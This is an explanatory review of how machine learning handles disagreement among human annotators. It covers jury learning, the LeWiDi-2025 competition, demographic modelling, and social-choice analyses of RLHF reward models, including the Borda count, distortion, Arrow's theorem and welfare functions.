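A model that predicts individuals still has to produce one decision if, for example, a website must either keep a comment or remove it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the website's operator choose whose predicted judgements count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. The procedure has four steps:

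1. **Predict each person's rating.** The model combines the text with an embedding for each annotator and embeddings for the groups she belongs to, such as her gender, race and political affiliation.
2. **Choose the jury's composition.** The operator fills twelve seats by description, for instance six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background.
3. **Sample juries.** For each new comment, the system draws annotators at random to fill the seats and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times with different jurors.
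4. **Take the median verdict.** The middle one of the 100 averages decides. A value of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

With only five juries, the averages might be 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6. The median is 1.1, so the comment counts as toxic, and the operator can see that two of the five juries would have decided otherwise. Using the median prevents a few unusual juries from determining the result.

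The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. The standard classifier was also less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The jury model's errors for the two groups were similar, at 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. On average, they had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of annotators, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. Using the juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators disagreed more often about the comments whose decisions changed (46.4% of the time) than about the others (37.2%).

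The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury, because the comparison also swaps one model for another. Even with the same mix of annotators, the jury model predicted the average rating of ten annotators more accurately than the other model, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41. So some verdicts would have changed even with a jury that matched the original pool. A fairer test would use the same model for both jury compositions.

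The jurors also never talk to each other, so the method is closer to a poll than to a trial. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who chose a jury of racists would get a racist classifier. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The methods above come from different studies with different data, which makes them hard to compare. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, short for "Learning With Disagreements", that gave 15 teams the same four datasets:

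- **Irony:** 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. A pool of 506 annotators judged whether each reply was ironic.
- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 responses to imagined situations, which 872 people rated from 1 to 6.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which four people rated from −5 to 5 for similarity.
- **Inference:** the first round of VariErr, in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another.

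Teams predicted each annotator's label in the perspectivist task and the distribution of labels for each item in the soft-label task. The organisers compared the teams' predictions with two baselines, one that guesses at random and one that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data.

Sorensen and Choi's system, Opt-ICL, won both tasks. The DeMeVa team came second. Its leading entries, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o ten past labels from each annotator, without further training. The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a BERT model on pairs of texts and annotators.

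These scores measure error in predicting individual annotators, so lower is better. For irony and inference, the score is the error rate. For the other two, it is the average distance between the prediction and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
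| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random guess | 0.499 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

On the irony dataset, the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 31.6% error rate from always giving the most common answer. Of the eight entries that predicted individual annotators' labels on this dataset, only Opt-ICL beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. The organisers suspect that the large number of annotators made the task difficult.

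In the soft-label task, the scores measure the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. For irony, the score is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual shares, so predicting a 90 to 10 split when the actual split is 70 to 30 scores 0.4. For sarcasm and paraphrase, the score is the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the actual ones.

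| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution | 0.518 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random guess | 0.687 | 1.543 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

All three teams built these distributions by averaging their predictions for individuals. On irony, all three beat the baseline, a better result than their scores on individuals would suggest. Errors about particular people can cancel out in an average, so a model can be useful for estimating how a group will divide even if it predicts each person's label poorly.

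twinhter did best on the two small datasets, where it had several hundred labels from each of four people, together with their written explanations. But the test sets for these contained only 50 items each.

When Ignatev and colleagues examined their models' errors, they found that the models copied annotators' habits well, such as one annotator's frequent use of 0 on the paraphrase scale. But the models often predicted agreement on texts that looked straightforward and had in fact divided people. In one exchange, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and silver rupees, and another person replies, "How old are you?" Most annotators found this ironic, although the words alone don't make it so.

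Another limitation of the competition was that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the teams never had to predict the labels of someone new. This matters for any developer who hopes to predict the wider public's views.

### Does it help to know who someone is?

A developer may know only a stranger's demographic details, and researchers disagree about how much these help. Xu and Jurgens warn that the gains may be slight, citing a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues. In a 2025 study, Orlikowski's group found that models given such details relied more on signals specific to each annotator than on patterns that hold for whole groups.

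Opt-ICL's results support the same conclusion. When Sorensen and Choi removed the demographic details from the prompts, the error rose slightly on the irony dataset, from 0.289 to 0.295, and did not change significantly on the other three datasets.

McMaster, which came fourth in the competition, reached a different conclusion. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, its model improved when given details about the annotators, and nationality and ethnicity helped most. However, its error on irony was still 0.311, statistically tied with always giving the most common answer.

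The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Sorensen and Choi measured what demographics add for a model that already has a person's past labels. If the prompt shows that someone chose the spiritual reply ten times before, knowing her religion adds little. McMaster's model had no such examples, so nationality could provide some of the information they would have given.

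Jury learning allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of information. A version given only people's groups had an error of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier and 0.61 for the full model. Groups alone therefore provided less than a third of the full model's improvement over the standard classifier.

Results from very small pools of annotators need particular care. If only one of a dataset's four annotators is a 26-year-old man from China, a model can use those details to recognise him without learning anything about young Chinese men. This may be why twinhter found annotators' details more useful on the datasets with only four people.

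### When separate heads made things worse

Separate heads can also fail on the items people disagree about most. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about almost half of the posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test data, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

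Muhumuza and colleagues trained one BERT model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate head for each of 106 annotators. They measured how often each model matched the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with full agreement | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Hateful or offensive only | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
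| Average confidence when wrong on those posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

With separate heads, the gap between agreed and disputed posts grew from 22 points to 28. On disputed posts that the majority called offensive, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 24.5%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot repair these labels and that developers should change how they collect them, for example by asking annotators to rate harm from 1 to 5.

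The gap itself is weaker evidence than it appears because some of the error is unavoidable, as in Inoshita's emotion data. Suppose 55% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 45% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority label is "hateful" 55% of the time. Even a model that predicted the population's percentages perfectly could therefore match the majority label on only 55% of such posts.

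This doesn't explain why separate heads did worse than majority training. One possible reason is that many heads had too little data. An annotator needed only 50 posts to get a head, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had already seen poor results from annotators with fewer than 1,000. Muhumuza and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from all the heads, which they admit can hide minority views that individual heads have learned. They could not try jury learning because HateXplain has no demographic details. Each head is meant to predict its own annotator's labels, but they did not report how well the heads did this.

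The separate heads did have one clear advantage. When the model was wrong about whether a post was hateful or offensive, it was much less confident. A website that sends uncertain cases to human moderators would catch more of these mistakes.

### Reasoning models and disagreement

Asking a capable language model to predict how annotators will disagree would be much cheaper than collecting several labels per item. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of people would choose a given label.

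One study compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with conventional models built on the same base. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons.

Conventional models usually did better when told to think step by step, so reasoning in itself was not the problem. On these items, they beat the same models answering immediately in 70% of comparisons. For chatbot preferences, the average error was 20 percentage points for conventional models that thought step by step, 24 for reasoning models and 27 for conventional models that answered immediately. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely helped.

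Ni and colleagues read a sample of the answers to find out why. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional models considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage a model to look for one here too. Newer models may do better, since those tested date from early 2025 or before. However, Xu and Jurgens cite a 2026 study that found something similar: long reasoning mostly determined the final answer and did little to improve the predicted split among annotators.

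None of these models was good at the task. On the most disputed items, the true share was always between one third and two thirds, so a fixed guess of 50% would be off by at most 17 points. Every type of model had a higher average error than that on every dataset. The comparison is a little unfair because the models' input didn't show that these items were disputed, but it shows how far their predictions leaned towards one side.

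Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than the best language models, including on all the emotion data. But on a random sample of chatbot replies, the small models could barely predict which pairs would divide people, and the best language model's predictions correlated with the actual disagreement at only 0.23.

### Predicting people nobody asked

Some researchers go further and use a model in place of human respondents. They might prompt it to answer as a 45-year-old Catholic woman from São Paulo, and repeat this with a thousand different descriptions to simulate a survey. If this worked, a developer could find out what people in rural India think of a chatbot's replies without asking anyone there.

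Xu and Jurgens report that descriptions of this kind explain only a small part of the variation in people's answers and risk exaggerating stereotypes, and that the results depend heavily on the prompt and the model. Language models also tend to show less disagreement than real people do, which a developer could mistake for consensus.

Models imitate an annotator better when they have a record of that person's past answers. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the four annotators in VariErr, including the reasons they gave for their labels. With no information about the annotator, a small Qwen model chose the same label as that person 47% of the time. Adding a written profile of the annotator's habits raised this to 49%, and adding both the profile and 50 past answers raised it to 55%. Fine-tuning on all of the annotator's training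 data, hundreds of labels and explanations, raised it to 64%.

They then trained the model to prefer the target's explanation to another annotator's explanation of the same label. This made the imitations more recognisable but did not improve the labels. Another language model matched answers to the correct one of the four annotators 33% of the time on VariErr, compared with 25% by chance, and 56% of the time on the paraphrase data. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on several measures, but were not consistently better at imitating individuals.

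Models best imitate annotators who have already answered hundreds of questions, but these are the people a developer least needs to simulate. Chen and colleagues say that imitating new annotators from only a few examples remains an unsolved problem, and that these models should not replace human judgement when the stakes are high.

A safer use is to extend answers that people have already given. A developer who has a few dozen labels from each of several hundred believers and atheists can estimate how both groups would divide over a new reply about grief, then check a sample of those estimates with real people. If the dataset contains no believers, describing one in a prompt is a poor substitute for their labels. Gordon and colleagues therefore designed their jury system not to fill seats from a group with too few annotators, and to alert the operator that more labels from that group are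 needed.

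## What does ordinary preference training do with a divided public?

Ordinary preference training reduces everyone's comparisons to one score per response, rather than trying to predict individual annotators. Research in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, has worked out which response gets the highest score when people disagree.

### The Bradley-Terry model

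Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses *a* and *b* have the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that an annotator chooses *a* is

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = e<sup>*r*(*a*)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*a*)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*b*)</sup>)

The probability that an annotator chooses one reply over another depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of annotators choose the secular reply to the grieving user over the spiritual one, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41.

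The formula assumes that each response has one shared score, and that people who choose the lower-scoring response do so by chance. It treats six non-believers and four believers as ten identical people who would each pick the spiritual reply 40% of the time. It also requires that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C 69% of the time. A public with settled disagreements need not follow that pattern.

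### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's faith or mood. They proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others across all voters.

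Suppose annotators compare three replies to "I'm struggling with a loss". Reply A is secular, B offers both secular and spiritual comfort, and C is purely spiritual. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each reply to each of the others, the sum of those shares (the Borda score), and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, with A's set to 0.

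| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (both) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C (spiritual) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A beats each rival 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score because it beats C unanimously.

If the formula predicts that a reply wins less often overall than it really does, raising the reply's score improves the fit. So at the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the replies by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. These fitted scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

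*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an equivalent example, with five people choosing a colour, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. But B is a reasonable winner, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises. They also give the standard criticism that it can favour bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

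The next stage of training can exaggerate the lead of whichever reply wins. RLHF multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. If the language model originally wrote A and B equally often, B's score lead of 0.31 could make it 1.4 times as likely as A under gentle training, or about 21 times as likely if the developer optimises ten times as hard.

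### The candidate set can decide the winner

If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and C had no chance of winning. Including C changes the result only because B does so well against it.

A can win even if C is still among the candidates. B's win rate against C is 40 percentage points higher than A's, but its win rate against the other candidates is 10 points lower, if we count a reply as even with a copy of itself. B therefore wins only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. In the Meta study, only about 4% of independently sampled replies were traditional. If purely spiritual replies were that rare, A would win. A technique such as negatively correlated sampling could make them common enough for B to win. So whoever chooses how to generate the candidates can change the result without changing the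 annotators.

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. A language model may write the same answer in a dozen wordings. Halpern and colleagues report that adding such copies can change the scores of other responses, even though the number of copies reflects how the model writes rather than what people want.

The result also depends on how a developer cleans the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. The grieving user might get a secular reply from one company and a mixed reply from another, even though both asked the same people the same questions.

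Often only one person labels each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities in this situation. But one label is weak evidence of what most people want. If a different random annotator judged each of the three pairs, A would beat both rivals only 36% of the time, and B would beat both 40%.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

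### What comparisons leave out

Whether B or A is better for the public depends on how strongly people feel, which the rankings do not show. Economists represent this with utility, a number for how much an outcome benefits someone. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite reply and 0 from their least favourite. If the 60% who prefer A get 0.9 from B, the average utility is 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A. If they get 0.2 from B, the averages are 0.52 for B and 0.6 for A. People can give the same comparisons in both cases.

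Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted scores rank responses by average utility if the hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every response. That fails when a few people care a lot about one response. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information raises utility by 10 for the 20% who need it and lowers everyone else's by 1 by wasting their time, including it raises average utility by 1.2. But 80% of users prefer the response without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

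They also ran a small simulation in which options had values between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone got a utility equal to the option's value. At 0.8 and above, half of the people got twice the value and half got nothing. An option at 0.9 therefore had a higher average utility than one at 0.5, but a lower Borda count (0.5 against 0.6). The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

Their remedy is distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns an average and a spread for each response. The probability that *a* beats *b* is the chance that a random draw from *a*'s range is higher than a random draw from *b*'s. A wide range can mean that people disagree for reasons missing from the data. The developer can inspect these cases or score responses cautiously, using the low end of their range.

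To test this, they used Anthropic's 2022 preference data, in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful reply in others. The hidden context was which question the annotator had answered, because the reward model's input did not include it. When they mixed the two kinds of data, the responses themselves could explain a 0.53 share of the variation in scores, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. The lower share for the mixed data revealed the conflict, even though the model was not given the hidden context.

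They then checked how the reward models scored pairs of safe and unsafe replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the unsafe reply higher in 25% of pairs. One distributional model did so in 32% when they used its average scores, but only 13% when they used the low end of each range. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

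The improvement came from caution about disputed replies. That caution makes sense when the dispute is about safety, but it could also let a small minority block harmless replies. Each reply was scored by the bottom 1% of its range, so a reply that most people loved and a few hated would score poorly. The experiment also combined two goals that Anthropic had chosen, and a conflict between those is much simpler than disagreement between many groups of people.

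### Distortion

Comparisons hide the strength of people's preferences, so a model trained on them can give people less average utility than it could have. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as distortion, which is the highest average utility a model could achieve divided by the average utility it achieves after training, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people might get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

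They give each person their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry formula. The probability that someone with utilities *u* chooses *a* over *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))))

Here β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. If β is 5, someone who gets a utility of 1 from one reply and 0 from the other chooses the better one 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, they choose the better one 62% of the time.

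Some loss of average utility is unavoidable when a method sees only one comparison per person. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from a spiritual reply and 0 from any of a large number of secular ones, while the other 80% get 0.1 from each secular reply and 0 from the spiritual one. With β at 5, the spiritual reply wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority leans only slightly the other way. The secular replies also split evenly against each other. All the replies therefore look equally good in the data, but the spiritual one has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08. The method cannot tell them apart, and because most of the replies are secular, it will usually pick a worse one.

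Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>). This bound is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

They then compare this limit with the guarantees of three training methods. In their analysis, RLHF is equivalent to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons, without giving responses scores. In the example with replies A, B and C, it would always choose A.

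Developers also usually limit how far training can move a language model from its starting point, so that it keeps its other abilities. This limit matters a great deal for RLHF and DPO.

| Method | Worst-case distortion with no limit on movement | Worst-case distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β for large β, and at most about β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |
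| Nash learning | About β/2 for large β | About β/2 for large β |

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the replies annotators compare and the replies the model can write. Suppose 97% of people get a utility of 1 from reply X, 0.2 from Y and 0 from Z. The other 3% get 1 from Z and 0 from X and Y. Nearly all comparisons include X. With β at 5, Z beats X 3.6% of the time, because of its few supporters, and Y beats X 3.2% of the time. Z therefore gets a higher score than Y, although its average utility is 0.03 and Y's is 0.19.

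This does no harm if the model can write X. But if it almost never wrote X before training and has to stay close to its starting point, it has to choose between Y and Z. RLHF pushes it towards Z, which gives people less than a sixth of the average utility of Y. In a similar example with β at 10, the loss is about 500-fold.

### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian after all?

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argues that RLHF does reasonably well at maximising average utility. It analyses a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch rather than from disagreement between people. Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers.

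If annotators compare replies in the same proportions as the starting model writes them, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. If the proportions differ, the distortion grows roughly with β × *B* in what Oko and colleagues consider a representative case. *B* is a limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often a reply appears in the comparisons and how often the model writes it. If no reply is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, *B* can be about 2.3.

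The two papers are consistent because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, however extreme, and explicitly leave open the case without one. The more optimistic assumption fairly describes a developer who collects comparisons between its own model's latest replies. It fits less well if the developer reuses a public dataset such as PRISM, whose replies came from other models. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited, even for a fixed β, if the two replies in each pair are not chosen independently. Methods that deliberately vary the candidate replies also break this independence, but that alone doesn't mean they cause large losses.

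Real losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured average utility with held-out ratings. With Nash learning, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28 on average, or 1.08 with a method that could serve groups differently. Coffee is an easy test, though, because few people have strong moral convictions about it.

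A low distortion also doesn't mean that a model serves everyone. If 60% of people want the secular reply, 40% want the other one, and nobody benefits from the reply they didn't want, a model that always gives the secular reply has a perfect distortion of 1 but does nothing for 40% of people.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

So far, each response's score has been independent of the others. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. As a result, it can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features.

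Suppose we measure two features of each reply, practical advice and warmth, relative to a standard reply R. Sixty percent of annotators like both, but care three times as much about warmth as about advice. The other 40% dislike advice and don't care about warmth. All the annotators compare four replies, including S, which has slightly less advice and slightly more warmth than R.

| Reply | Advice | Warmth | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted score |
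|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers S to R. The groups disagree about the other five pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. The best fit gives advice a weight of about 0.19 and warmth about 0.13. S gains less from its extra warmth than it loses from having less advice, so it scores below R.

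Other weights would rank S above R, but they would fit the disputed pairs worse. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this trade-off to spending a limited budget. Large score gaps fit disputed pairs badly because they make the minority's choices very improbable. This limits how far training can separate the replies' scores, so it separates them where doing so most improves the fit. R and S are so similar that the formula predicts a split close to 50–50 whichever comes first, so ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit.

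Ge and colleagues use three replies and a near-copy of each, but Hollender and Kraiczy note that one copy is enough. The original proof also contains a wrong value for the weights, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that it can be corrected. The result extends beyond the Bradley-Terry formula to a broad class of convex loss functions, which developers usually choose because they are easier to minimise.

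### How far do these results reach real training?

Real reward models are large neural networks. Their last step is often linear, but developers often train the features and the weights together, whereas Ge and colleagues' proof assumes the features are fixed. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case. A model that could give every response its own score would rank responses as the Borda count does, so it would never contradict a unanimous preference.

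More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their weights. Their construction uses more elaborate sets of replies as the model becomes more flexible, with 112 replies for a polynomial of degree 10. The proofs don't show that the failure is likely. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that linear models respect unanimity under idealised conditions, in which the differences between compared replies are equally large and point evenly in all directions. Even then, the models can overrule majorities.

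Unanimity is rare among large groups of annotators, and a mistake between two nearly identical replies hardly matters. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned about training based on a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where each principle acts as a voter. There, the same failure could give one reply a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Some evidence comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, who fitted linear reward models to a real dataset of individual annotators' choices and counted how often the models' scores contradicted a unanimous or majority preference. A model designed to avoid such contradictions had 16% fewer than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which means the ordinary model contradicted some preferences that most or all annotators shared. The figure combines unanimous and majority preferences, so it doesn't show how many of the contradicted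 preferences were unanimous.

The Borda result is probably more relevant to large reward models, because it doesn't need a linear model and becomes more accurate as the model becomes more flexible. But it assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt. In practice a prompt may have only one or two, so the model also relies on what annotators chose for similar prompts, and its scores for a given prompt may not match the Borda count.

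The result also applies only to differences that the prompt doesn't reveal. If a user writes that she has been praying every night since her husband died, a reward model can learn to score the spiritual reply higher, provided annotators judged enough similar prompts with the user's faith in mind.

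## Which rules could replace the average?

Ordinary preference training ranks responses by something close to a Borda count, although hardly any developers intend this. Developers could instead deliberately choose one of the dozens of rules from social choice theory, though the theory also shows that none is perfect.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied methods that combine many people's rankings into one. He asked for four things:

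1. The method works for any rankings that people might have.
2. The result is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
4. Whether the result puts A above B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rule that meets all four conditions is a dictatorship, in which the result follows one person's preferences regardless of what anyone else wants.

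Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with an example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Suppose 23 annotators rank three replies to the grieving user, where A offers secular comfort, C offers spiritual comfort and B offers both.

| Annotators | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
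| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Twelve annotators prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so the majority votes on the pairs form a cycle. To break the cycle, a method has to consider something besides the votes on each pair, which the fourth condition forbids.

Three well-known voting rules break the cycle, and each picks a different winner. The Borda count picks C. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, because the fewest people rank it first, and then picks A over B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, which is A over B, and picks B.

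Conitzer and colleagues draw the standard conclusion that a method based on rankings has to relax the fourth condition. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because the method can then consider how far apart someone ranks two replies. Someone who ranks A first and B last out of ten replies probably feels more strongly about that pair than someone who ranks them next to each other. However, the choice of candidate replies can then affect the winner. The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer collects ratings that are comparable between people, or accepts a mixture of replies instead of a ranking.

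### Making the rule explicit

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining conflicting feedback, because RLHF already combines it in a way that is opaque or flawed. They suggest two ways to apply the rule. In the simpler one, several people rank the replies to each prompt, a voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In the other, a model learns to predict individuals' ratings from their characteristics, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a simulated representative population into one reward.

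A chatbot could simulate a vote each time someone asks a question. It would write many candidate replies and return the winner, or list several winners that together represent the voters. The paper doesn't test any of this, and simulated votes depend on predicting people's views without asking them, which models still do poorly.

### Welfare functions

If a developer has ratings, a welfare function can combine them. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a standard family of these functions, in which one number, α, sets how much inequality matters. For people with utilities *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>*n*</sub>, welfare is

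*W*<sub>α</sub> = ((*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>1−α</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* utilities) replaces it. As α grows without limit, welfare approaches the utility of the worst-off person.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Response 1 gives them utilities of 9 and 1, and response 2 gives them 4 and 4.

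| Rule | α | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum | ∞ | 1 | 4 |

The average selects response 1, while the other two rules select response 2. The responses tie when α is 0.5, so choosing α means deciding how much total benefit to give up for a more equal result.

Group size matters too. If the first group makes up 80% of people, the geometric mean of response 1 rises to 5.8 and response 1 wins. Its minimum is still 1, because the minimum doesn't depend on group size.

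The main objection to welfare functions is that one person's 4 may not mean the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues assume it does, for simplicity. Suppose the second group uses numbers ten times as large, so its utilities are 10 and 40 instead of 1 and 4. Response 2 now has the higher average (22 to 9.5) and response 1 has the higher minimum (9 to 4), so both rules give the opposite result from before, although nobody's preferences have changed.

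The geometric mean still ranks response 2 higher by the same ratio. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, recommends the geometric mean partly for this reason. But its ranking can change depending on where each group's scale starts. If we add 10 to the second group's original utilities, the geometric mean ranks response 1 higher (9.9 to 7.5), while the average's ranking doesn't change. This is awkward for reward models, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gaps between scores, so a developer has to pick the zero point for each group.

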